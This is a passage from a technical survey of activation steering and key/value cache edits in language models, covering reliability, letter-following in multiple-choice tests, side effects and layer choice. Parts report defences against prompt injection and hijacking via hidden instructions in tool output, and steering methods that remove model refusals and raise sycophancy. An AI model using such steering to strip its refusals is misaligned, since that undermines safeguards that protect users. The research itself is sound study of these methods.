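| Model | Unsteered | Prompt | V-Steer | V-Steer and prompt | HieraCRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
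| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 65.2 |

V-Steer's gains vary widely between tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raises the score for following simple rules from 14.5% to 77.1%, but the score for protecting secret information rises only from 11.3% to 19.4%. When instructions are hidden in tool output, the score stays at zero with V-Steer alone and reaches 11% when the prompt is added. V-Steer is therefore a poor defence for agents that read web pages and files, where hidden instructions are a particular danger.

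High resistance scores can also be misleading. With the user's conflicting text completely suppressed, raising the multiplier for the system's text from 2.5 to 4.25 increased resistance to hijacking from 30.0% to 76.7%, but halved the score for extracting information from a text, from 46.3% to 23.2%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* attributes some of the apparent resistance to incoherent output, which doesn't carry out any task, including the attacker's.

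The edit lowers scores even when there is nothing to correct. When the system and user agree, Llama 3.1 8B loses 2.0 points on average, but 7.5 and 8.6 on the two safety tests. Applying the whole-message version to MMLU cuts accuracy from 66.1% to 57.6%, which is unsurprising, since it shrinks the values of the question itself. Reducing the values of the user's message by only a quarter limits the loss to 1.9 points, but the model then follows the system's instruction in 60.6% of the Control Illusion conflicts instead of 82.9%.

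### Whether a subspace is needed

V-Steer multiplies a whole value by 3.5, which keeps its direction, so it needs no calibration set to find a direction and can't get the sign wrong. It works because the prompt already contains the content it strengthens. The values of the tokens in the request for English already encode that request, and scaling them gives it more weight.

This makes the modest results of PRISM-ΔV look less conclusive. Ge and colleagues found that value edits helped much less than key edits, but their value edits amplified only a learned part of each value, with a gain of at most 0.5. V-Steer multiplies the whole value vector by 3.5, which corresponds to a gain of 2.5. The tasks and models also differed, so values may matter more for instructions than for facts. Still, value edits can clearly be powerful, even without a learned subspace.

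Steering without a direction is harder when the prompt contains no text to strengthen. A bare question has no worked example, so cache steering has to take its vector from other prompts. One direction per layer was still enough to lengthen the reasoning, and neither Belitsky and colleagues nor Pustovit needed a subspace of higher rank.

Restricting V-Steer to a subspace might still make it less damaging. The value of a token in a user's message carries the subject of the question as well as the unwanted instruction, and V-Steer shrinks both. A projection that isolated the instruction might preserve more of the MMLU score at the same level of obedience. Nobody has compared V-Steer with and without the projection on the same heads and prompts.

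## Why steering fails on some inputs and answer formats

An edit can improve a model's average score while pushing many individual answers the wrong way. It can also raise a multiple-choice score without changing the judgement the test is meant to measure. Most of the evidence for both problems comes from adding mean-difference vectors to the residual stream. One experiment edits the outputs of attention heads, which is close to editing values, but applying these findings to keys is mostly inference.

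### Averages that hide wrong-way effects

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of steering on individual inputs, whereas early work mostly reported averages. They applied CAA to two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets of two-option questions about personality, sycophancy, risky goals and similar traits. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how far the score of the answer showing the trait exceeded the other answer's score, and fitted a straight line to these differences against strength. If the line slopes down, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

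The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. An average can easily hide this. For example, if a vector raises the margin by 3 on two thirds of the questions and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average gain is still about 1.3.

Answer labels explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that A and B (or Yes and No) marked the desired answer equally often, but the vectors still worked better when the desired answer had one label, and the favoured label differed between datasets. Balancing keeps the label out of the average vector, but the model can still be easier to push toward one label than the other.

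The vectors usually still worked, though less well, after a new instruction told the model to show more or less of the trait. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and new prompts. This is a drawback because steering is usually meant to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same unreliability on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B. They computed each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer, but the choice made no consistent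 difference.

Most published scores for key and value edits are totals, which don't show how many answers got worse. The largest gain Belitsky and colleagues report for cache steering is 58 more correct answers. Steering could have corrected 58 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 158 and spoiled 100. SEKA's scores on CounterFact are near-perfect, so it can't have spoiled many answers there, but steering a model toward a marked sentence is much easier than steering a trait.

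### Which behaviours resist a single vector

Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predict how well steering will work for a behaviour, and both need only the training activations. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each training pair's activation difference.

The other is separation along the steering direction:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

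where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each class after projection onto the line through the two class means. If the means are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give d′ = 4 and two distinct clusters. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the clusters overlap heavily. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher separation both went with larger effects and fewer wrong-way questions.

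*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, measures how much the individual differences cancel out when they are averaged. It divides their average length by the length of their mean, which is the steering vector. This ratio would be 1 if all the differences pointed the same way, and it grows as they cancel. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second. A typical difference would then point about 60 degrees away from the steering vector even in the most steerable datasets.

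The thesis suggests that choosing prompts whose differences agree more doesn't improve steering. Adding instructions or worked examples raised agreement so much that, for some prompt types, vectors from ten pairs nearly matched those from 500, but the vectors steered no better. Perhaps the differences agree more because the prompts share an instruction, which needn't bring the differences closer to the direction that controls the behaviour. The prompt type also affected which questions steering worked well on, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. A question that moves the wrong way under one vector may therefore move the right way under another.

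Braun also reports that a linear classifier fully separated the two classes even in datasets where steering works badly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was fitted to. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts by their geometry. In the most common type, which accounts for 30% to 90% of failures depending on the task, the unsteered activation has a negative component along the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. It could also mean that the activation starts further away and needs stronger steering. Another 10% to 27% of failures occur where small perturbations have large, erratic effects, and stronger steering probably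 wouldn't help those.

No single strength makes a fixed vector work for inputs that need opposite shifts. Suppose two thirds of inputs need a shift of +2 along some direction and the other third need −1. The average shift, +1, moves the second group the wrong way, and raising the strength moves it further. The thesis attributes most of the unreliability to this kind of mismatch. The lengths of the differences varied about as much, relative to their average, in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones, so variation in their direction is the more likely cause.

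### Steering toward a letter instead of a meaning

Tan and colleagues showed that answer labels affect how well steering works. *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, an audit from August 2026, tests whether a vector mostly steers toward the label itself.

Its main dataset, NormBank, classifies behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. On a boat, for instance, cooking is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The audit prompts models to answer A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. It records the residual stream just before the answer and computes mean-difference vectors from one class to another. A vector from taboo to expected raises the score of C, but this could be because it changes how the model classifies the behaviour or because it raises the score of the letter C regardless of the behaviour.

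The audit tests whether the vector carries an answer's meaning or its letter by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that carries the meaning "expected" should favour A, while one that carries the old letter should still favour C. The next table shows averages over four models and three pairs of classes. Each number is the change in the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the source answer, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

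| Meaning of A / B / C | Push toward the original letter | Push toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vectors still push toward the original letters after every reassignment, but most of their push toward the meaning disappears. Vectors that only raised the old target letter and lowered the old source letter by the same amount would have an average meaning score, over the three pairs of classes, of zero in the three rows that swap two letters and about −1.5 in the two rows that move all three. The measured values are all higher, though one only barely, so the vectors seem to carry some meaning.

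In these prompts, each letter also has a fixed row. The audit therefore tested every combination of the six assignments, six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3). In all four models, the vector's effect depended more on the label than on the row. A vector that favoured C also favoured Z and 3, though much less. In Mistral 7B, the effect fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model in which the effect depended more on the meaning than on the label.

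The letter effect was just as strong on the 309 pairs that models answered correctly under all six assignments, so the models' weakness at the task doesn't seem to explain it. Without steering, they got 47% to 51% right, where guessing gives 33%.

### Where the letter effect sits

The audit uses its SVD of the gradients of letter-score differences, taken just before the answer, to find the directions that select a letter. These directions span a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, out of several thousand. The audit then splits each steering vector into the parts inside and outside this subspace.

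| Vector added | Share of squared length | Push toward the original letter | Push toward the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole steering vector | 100% | 0.215 | 0.018 |
| Part inside the subspace | 15.4% | 0.207 | 0.011 |
| Part outside the subspace | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Average gradient, same length as the whole vector | – | 0.417 | – |

These effects are changes in probability, averaged over the five reassignments. A part of the vector with less than a sixth of its squared length produces 96% of the letter effect. Deleting that part doesn't leave a cleaner vector for the meaning, because the rest has almost no effect. The last row is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who relies on multiple-choice scores. Its vector is computed purely from the letters' sensitivity to the residual stream, without comparing taboo and expected behaviour, yet it changes the letters' probabilities almost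 twice as much as the real steering vector does.

Taking the vector from the end of the scenario, before the question and options appear, cuts the letter effect by 98%, but it also cuts the small effect on meaning by more than half. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest vectors come from the point where a model is about to produce the behaviour. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model is also about to produce a letter at that point, so the strongest vectors may also have the largest letter effect.

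One of the audit's experiments adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, which is equivalent to adding the same vector to every value a head reads. The heads were selected by how well a classifier can read the label from their outputs. In the three models where this steering worked, the push toward the original letters stayed between 6.3 and 7.3 after reassignment, compared with 7.5 before. The push toward the meaning ranged from −3.1 to 1.7. DISCO-V could therefore also steer toward letters rather than meaning if its vectors came from answer letters, though a value edit would reach all the heads that share those values. There is no comparable test for keys.

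Steering failed on the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this experiment, although the label could be read from its best head with 78.5% accuracy.

Steering does not always follow the answer letters. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the effect followed the letters in three models and the meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which classifies actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments. The Social Chemistry test used earlier layers, a different strength and different kinds of pairs, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Depth is a plausible cause, since vectors from halfway through the models also slightly favoured the meaning on NormBank.

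Averaging the vectors from all six letter assignments partly solved the problem. Three of the four models then followed the meaning more than the letter, and the fourth followed the letter only slightly more. Averaging lowered the score in the original format from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models had to answer in words instead of letters. Neither vector made the models better at telling the chef from the engineer, because a fixed vector pushes both cases toward the same answer. The rate at which the models ranked the two correctly fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

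Steering can also affect written answers and multiple-choice scores differently. The audit applied published vectors for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination to two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector shifted the models strongly towards the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but didn't make them refuse more in open conversation. The sycophancy vector had no reliable effect in multiple choice but raised sycophancy in written answers by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Three language models judged the answers, and their scores on a sample of 180 correlated closely with people's (r = 0.93).

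### What this means for subspaces calibrated on an answer letter

Hao and colleagues calibrate their multiple-choice subspace on a single token, the letter of the correct answer. Nobody has applied the audit to Self-Policy Distillation, so what follows is inference.

The last layer is the easiest to analyse. A letter's score is the dot product of the final residual stream with that letter's output vector. If nearly all the probability falls on A, B, C and D, and we ignore the last feed-forward network and the normalisation, the gradients that reach the residual stream all lie in the three-dimensional space of differences between the four output vectors. Each query head maps these three directions back to the values through its own output matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each value head, so the gradients on its values span at most 12 of 128 directions. The method keeps 64 directions,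 so it would keep every direction that selects a letter and fill the remaining places, at least 52, with weak gradients from the parts of the model that this estimate leaves out.

Gradients in the middle layer pass through many later layers and should contain more information about the question itself. The projection also can't favour C, because it has no sign and the correct letter varies between examples. But the subspace may preserve the model's ability to give an answer in the right form better than its ability to work the answer out, which is a different danger from the one in the audit. That would fit the odd result that multiple-choice directions and training text helped far more on GSM8K than on SVAMP. It would also fit the failure on the two-trains problem, although the directions there came from programming.

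To test whether the directions represent the skill or the answer letters, one could recompute the subspace with X/Y/Z as labels, or with the full text of the correct option, and measure its overlap with the original. This would take little compute. Two random subspaces with half of the full rank already overlap by 50% on average, so only an overlap well above that would suggest that the directions represent the skill.

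### Side effects on other behaviours

A vector may control the intended behaviour and still change others. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) steered three models with five methods to remove refusals or to reduce hallucination or bias, and tested them on 18 datasets. All five methods edit the residual stream, and one also edits the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, but none edits keys or values directly.

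Steering worked best at removing refusals. Two methods closed more than half of the gap to full compliance in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they also tended to make the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Across all the experiments, scores for social behaviours such as these fell by up to 76%. Such side effects are hard to predict from the target behaviour. Removing refusals reduced accuracy on simple moral questions by up to 26%, and steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

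Siu and colleagues summarise side effects as the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets. By this measure, a 20-point change on one dataset out of 16 gives a total of only 5%, so a modest total can hide a serious problem on a single dataset.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, whereas GSM8K scores collapsed when attention moved away from important tokens. The two experiments chose their settings very differently. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, while the GSM8K experiment chose strengths only for their steering effect. Removing the filter often more than doubled the side effects here too. The reasoning tests were also multiple choice, so the models had less opportunity to get a number wrong partway through a calculation.

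Another way to limit the damage is to steer only when the prompt resembles those that need it. For refusals, this was as effective as steering without the filter and had about as few side effects as steering with it. It worked less well for bias because the prompts looked so much like ordinary instructions that the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Value edits have side effects too, since V-Steer reduced performance on safety tests when the system and user instructions agreed, but nobody has measured these effects across as many behaviours.

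### Whether more directions help

A common response to these failures is that one direction is too few. This can mean using a subspace to help choose a better fixed vector, or letting the edit vary with the input.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) takes the first approach. For each concept c, it measures the spread S_c of the activations around the average of all the concepts' means. It then forms

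A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other concepts),

and keeps the leading eigenvectors of A, often 32 of them. These are directions along which the target concept varies much more than the others do. The steering vector, which the method adds to the residual stream, is the target's mean minus the overall mean, projected onto this subspace.

The clearest evidence for the projection comes from a test on ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples were deliberately drawn from a single topic, which skewed the average toward that topic. Without the projection, the vector pointed largely along the topic direction (cosine similarity 0.85), and its score fell by 46%. With the projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

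Results on ordinary benchmarks are also good. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, on a scale of 0 to 2 for AxBench, which tests open-ended concepts, and 0 to 100 for the others:

| Method | AxBench | TruthfulQA | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Mean difference | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Projected vector | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Short prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

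The projected vector beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It also had the advantage of using examples of many other concepts, whereas a plain mean difference uses one comparison set. But on AxBench, projecting a vector that already used the overall mean still raised its score by 0.17 to 0.19 points, so the subspace itself evidently helps.

The projection can only remove confounds that the other concepts share, so it probably wouldn't fix letter-following without balanced labels. If C always marks the expected behaviour in the training data, the activations for that behaviour also stand out along the direction that selects C, and the projection would likely keep that direction. The average scores also don't show whether the projection reduces the number of inputs that steering shifts in the wrong direction.

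Low-rank steering that depends on the input addresses the wrong-way problem more directly. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* proposed it in 2024 as LoReSt, which adds a vector that is a linear function of the current activation. In the earlier example, some inputs need a shift of +2 and others −1. Suppose that a second coordinate y is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Adding 0.5 + 1.5y then gives each group the shift it needs, which no fixed vector can do. But an unusual input with y = 5 would be shifted by 8, so a rule fitted to a narrow set of examples can badly overshoot on other inputs.

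In a toy classification task, LoReSt beat fixed vectors when the required change was complex, but it needed more data for easy changes. The work included no experiments with language models. The key edits of SEKA and PRISM-Δ also depend on the input, but they can amplify a component that points the wrong way because their subspaces have no sign.

### Steering against prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is prompting. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on targets at three levels of detail. The broadest target might be to sound enthusiastic, the next to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific to include the word "hooray". The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three domains. Each score runs from 0 to 4 and combines how well the output meets the target with its fluency and relevance.

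| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on preferences (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

Steering does as well as the prompt for broad aims, but the mean-difference vector is almost useless for producing an exact word. The other two models show the same pattern. This makes sense because the vector pushes every token in the same direction, while "hooray" needs a strong push at one or two points and none elsewhere. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that prompts work roughly this way, strongly changing the activations of some tokens while barely affecting others. They trained steering models to imitate this by choosing a strength for each token. These models outperformed existing steering methods and compared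 well with prompting on AxBench and on steering personas.

A broader test in October 2026 was less favourable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on two Gemma 2 models and up to 500 concepts. It measured side effects at a range of steering strengths, including effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model without causing more side effects. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a two-point scale but clearly worsened the other scores. Methods that learn their edits by training generally had better trade-offs than those that compute a direction from averages. When the prompts were in other languages, steering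 often still produced the target effect, but fluency and relevance declined more.

These results don't fully contradict the good scores of the contrastive subspaces, which weren't among the 23 methods. Both papers find prompting strongest for AxBench-style concepts, which are often specific topics. The subspace method's advantage is in truthfulness, personality and emotion, where it was compared with one short instruction. A better prompt might score higher than that instruction did.

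Steering's advantage over a system prompt may grow in long conversations. In a test with Qwen3-8B and five concepts, the share of replies that were both fluent and on target fell from 91% to 71% over 20 turns with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with the projected vector. With the ordinary mean-difference vector, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. The cache keeps the keys and values of earlier steered replies, so any flaw in the vector affects later turns through the cache as well as through the edits made on those turns.

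The 23 methods also don't include SEKA, PRISM-Δ, DISCO, V-Steer or cache steering, so the evidence comparing key and value edits with prompting comes from narrower tests. In those tests, V-Steer far outperformed prompting, while cache steering only matched it.

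## Which layers and heads to edit

Cache steering edits all layers, while Self-Policy Distillation edits only two. Within a layer, some methods edit every head and others edit only some. Most of these choices are based on convention or on measurements of the unsteered model. Of the methods in the table, only Knowledge Packs compares edits at different depths.

| Method | Vectors | Depth | Basis |
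|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Policy Distillation | Keys and values | A middle layer and the last | Default setting |
| Cache steering | Mostly values | Every layer | Design choice |
| SEKA | Keys | Largest shifts in middle-to-late layers | Measurement without steering |
| PRISM-Δ on Qwen3-4B | Keys and values | Largest key shifts in middle layers, largest value shifts in late ones | Measurement without steering |
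| Knowledge Packs | Stored values | Middle third gives 80% to 100% of the gain, late third 0% to 5% | Separate edits to each third |

Hao and colleagues justify their two layers with earlier research on distillation, in which a model's intermediate activations were useful for training another model. That is a reason to use intermediate activations, but not to prefer those two layers for a projection.

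SEKA chooses which heads to edit by how much their keys shift between relevant and irrelevant questions. In four sizes of Qwen3, Li and colleagues found that these shifts were small in the early layers and larger in the middle-to-late layers, about where earlier research had found "retrieval heads", which fetch information from the context. Ge and colleagues repeated the measurement for values. In Qwen3-4B, the key shift averages 0.175 in the middle layers, and the value shift averages 0.307 in the late layers. The two shifts are only weakly correlated across heads (r = 0.34), so a head whose keys shift a lot may have values that shift little.

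### Editing one third of the layers at a time

Pustovit added the value vector for careful programming to one third of the layers at a time, using the strength that had worked best for all layers. The scores are the number of defensive patterns per program.

| Layers edited | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| Early third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
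| Late third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |

Editing twelve middle layers in Qwen reproduces the whole gain, while editing eleven middle layers in Llama reproduces 80% of it. Pustovit's figure of 92% for Llama is a share of the raw score, not of the gain.

Across 15 programs, editing Qwen's late layers changes its score by only one pattern in one program. Editing the middle layers adds about 20 patterns in Qwen and 12 in Llama, which is harder to attribute to chance.

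The experiment may understate the effect of editing early layers, because Pustovit edits the cache after the model has processed the prompt. An early edit then can't change the prompt's keys and values in later layers, whereas a hook active during the prompt would. The three thirds might therefore rank differently for methods that edit during the prompt.

### A signal in late values that steering doesn't use

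Editing values in late layers does nothing, which seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that values respond most to the question in those layers.

The shift shows that information about the question has reached a token by that layer. An edit changes the answer only if the rest of the model turns it into different output scores, and after a late edit few layers remain to do this. Torop and colleagues' results also suggest that detecting information in a layer doesn't mean an edit there will work, since concepts were easy to separate in the keys even though adding the same vector to every key should cancel out in the softmax.

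*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* gives a clearer example from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. A small network trained on the activations of layer 5 correctly predicted the next item in sequences such as days of the week 91% of the time. Yet adding a mean-difference steering vector toward one answer, "November", had no measurable effect even at layer 13. The small network may have computed the next item from the words in the list, but the activations still contained enough information to give the answer.

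The paper also reports that a simpler linear classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including layers where steering fails. This is weaker evidence because only 10 of the 433 sequences had "November" as the answer. If the classifier's task was to separate those 10 from the rest, it could have scored 97.7% by always choosing "not November".

The late peak may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Ge and colleagues measure the plain distance between two values without dividing by their length, so a layer with longer values shows a larger shift for the same relative change. The two experiments also differ in that one follows a single answer word as the question changes, while the other adds a coding style to a whole cache.

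Across models, the size of the shift only loosely predicts the effect of an edit. The average key shift divided by the average value shift is 1.02, 0.74 and 0.58 in the three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, and 1.33 in Gemma3-4B. On BiasBios, editing values alone helps more where this ratio is lower, adding 2.6, 2.9 and 3.8 points in the Qwen models and 0.2 in Gemma3-4B. This pattern does not hold on the long prompts, where adding value edits to key edits helps both Gemma models and hurts all three Qwen models.

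Value edits in late layers can be useful. In the experiment by Sinii and colleagues, part of a large gain in math performance passed through the value input of one head in the last layer.

### Predicting the layer from the model's own output matrix

Trying every layer is slow, so two studies from 2026 try to identify the best one before any steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. A_lin is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token the highest score, and computing it requires no training.

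The paper tested this on five kinds of prompt: sums, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies. In Gemma 2 2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25, A_lin was zero through layer 15 for all five kinds and peaked at layer 23 or 24 for four of them. Across layers, its correlation with the effect of steering ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. However, both tend to rise with depth, and the pooled correlation was 0.51 after controlling for layer number.

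Steering the layer with the highest A_lin, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6% of the best layer's effect in all five cases. But always steering the second-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, gave between 79% and 100%. Excluding the last layer mattered for geography, where A_lin peaked in that layer but steering it had only 0.1% of the effect of steering layer 22. The test was small, with five steering vectors, two of which came from only three or four examples of the target answer.

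A_lin is more useful for predicting whether steering a concept will work at all. Across the paper's 24 pairs of contrasting words, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with matched prompts, the highest A_lin in any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Pairs with an A_lin near zero make the prediction easier because steering hardly affects them. Without those pairs, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but remained between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

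The pair "even" and "odd" was an exception. Its A_lin was a moderate 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. Applying the output matrix to the steering vector itself gave more than 13,000 other tokens a higher score than "odd".

The paper also grouped failed prompts by five measurements at the layer with the highest A_lin. Besides the prompts with a negative component along the steering direction and those where small perturbations have erratic effects, it found two other types:

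- Between 10% and 35% of failures looked just like successes, and the correct token ranked second to fifth. Here the model nearly had the answer, so checking only its top choice exaggerates the failure.
- In about 10%, the activation had little of the concept and small perturbations barely changed the output. The paper takes this to mean that the model hardly processed the prompt.

It suggests trying a neighbouring layer for the erratic cases. The groups were only moderately distinct, and the percentages come from three kinds of prompt, so they are rough.

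### Predicting the layer from agreement between prompts

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. They steered three chat models toward 20 styles and topics, such as hedging, sycophancy and constant references to cooking. For each style or topic, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions and recorded 500 activation differences at the last prompt token.

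Their alignment measure is the average cosine similarity between these differences at each layer. It is high at layers where the instructions move the activation in the same direction whatever the question. This study uses alignment to choose a layer. Braun and colleagues used a similar measure to predict which behaviours respond to steering.

Each trial tested one layer and strength by generating 100 steered answers and having a language model judge them. An automated search over all layers needed an average of 13.7 trials to come within 5% of the best score it would find. When Robertson and colleagues limited the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, it needed an average of 8.2 trials, and the best score changed by only 0.16 on a 100-point scale. The reduction in trials was largest in Llama 3.3 70B, where 15 layers are less than a fifth of the model.

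Searching only a fixed band of layers might save nearly as much. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the best layer was between 28 and 34 for 16 of the 20 concepts. In the 80-layer Llama model, it was between 24 and 45 for 19 of the 20. The best layer was mostly around or just before the middle of the model, though Robertson and colleagues call it highly concept-dependent. A search limited to that region would be a fairer baseline than a search of every layer. The one exception in Llama was a professional tone, which worked best at layer 5 with a weak vector. A chat model already sounds professional, so almost any weak edit would score well.

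Restricting the search noticeably hurt results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. The clearest case was steering Gemma 2 2B to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Alignment at the end of the prompt pointed to earlier layers, but the best results came from layers 24 and 25, and the restricted search lost 9.1 points. The warning sign was a mismatch between alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment over the response. Adding the 15 layers with the best alignment over the response reduced the failures from eight to four.

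Robertson and colleagues found other causes of poor steering besides the choice of layer. A few unusually long differences can dominate the average vector, and scaling every difference to the same length added up to 6.5 points in Gemma 3 27B. The differences from one or two instruction pairs sometimes point in a different direction from the rest. Dropping those pairs helped in 6 of the 60 combinations, by at most 3.2 points.

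They found no such remedy when the direction itself changes from question to question. They measure this change with granularity, which is the average similarity between differences from the same question divided by the average similarity over all pairs of differences. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.5, the granularity is 1.2. Higher granularity went with lower best scores (correlation −0.46) and slower searches. This is the same problem that arises when inputs need different shifts, and a single vector can't solve it even at a better layer.

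### Single words and ways of writing

The two studies seem to differ on which layers work best, even in the same model family. In Gemma 2 2B, steering toward a single word worked best at layers 22 to 24. In its chat version, the best layer for 15 of the 20 styles and topics was between 14 and 19.

The difference is probably because a vector near the end of the model can raise the score of a particular word almost directly, whereas a style has to affect many different words, each of which must fit its sentence. A style vector therefore needs enough layers after it to compute what the style means at each point. Pustovit's result for careful programming fits this pattern. So does a test in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, in which steering a 16-layer Llama model against refusal worked from layer 8 onwards but not in the first three layers.

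This also suggests a risk in choosing layers by A_lin. A_lin is highest where activations align with output tokens, and in those layers a vector could most easily promote a word or an answer letter without changing the underlying judgement. For example, someone steering toward honesty with multiple-choice examples could end up choosing the layer where the vector is best at promoting an answer letter such as C.

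Both studies edit only the residual stream. Alignment would be easy to compute for values, and for keys if the designer accounts for position. A_lin can't be applied to keys in the same way, because they affect only attention scores and never enter the residual stream. A value enters it after being multiplied by its head's output matrix, so it could then be scored with the output matrix. V-Steer's attribution already uses a similar calculation to choose heads rather than layers.

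### Mapping pairs of layers with a Jacobian

Gradients offer a more general way to compare depths. If h_ℓ is the residual stream at an earlier layer and h_m the stream at a later one, the layer-to-layer Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives

J = ∂h_m / ∂h_ℓ.

Adding a small vector v to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the stream at a later layer m by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the stream at layer m with respect to the stream at layer ℓ. If J triples the first entry of a vector and halves the second, then (1, 0) becomes (3, 0) and (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5), so the first edit has six times as much effect at layer m. The SVD of J finds the directions that J amplifies most and least, even when they don't line up with single entries.

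Repeating this for every pair of layers shows where an edit grows and where it fades. Comparing the direction of Jv with that of the mean-difference vector computed at layer m also shows whether the edit has turned into the intended direction. Automatic differentiation can carry v forward through all later layers in one pass, so mapping a 32-layer model takes about 32 passes per prompt and never requires the full matrix.

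*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* includes a rough version of this calculation. It adds ten random vectors at a layer, each 1% as long as the activation, and measures how far the output scores move per unit of length. On sums, Gemma 2 2B's sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 in the last layer. Steering tended to work best where sensitivity was low, with a pooled correlation of −0.71. Some of this correlation may reflect depth, because the residual stream usually grows longer in later layers and normalisation shrinks the effect of a vector of fixed length.

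The gradients that Hao and colleagues use on keys and values are a special case of the Jacobian in which the later quantity is one number, the loss. A single backward pass can compute these gradients for every layer, so one could compare all layers before choosing two.

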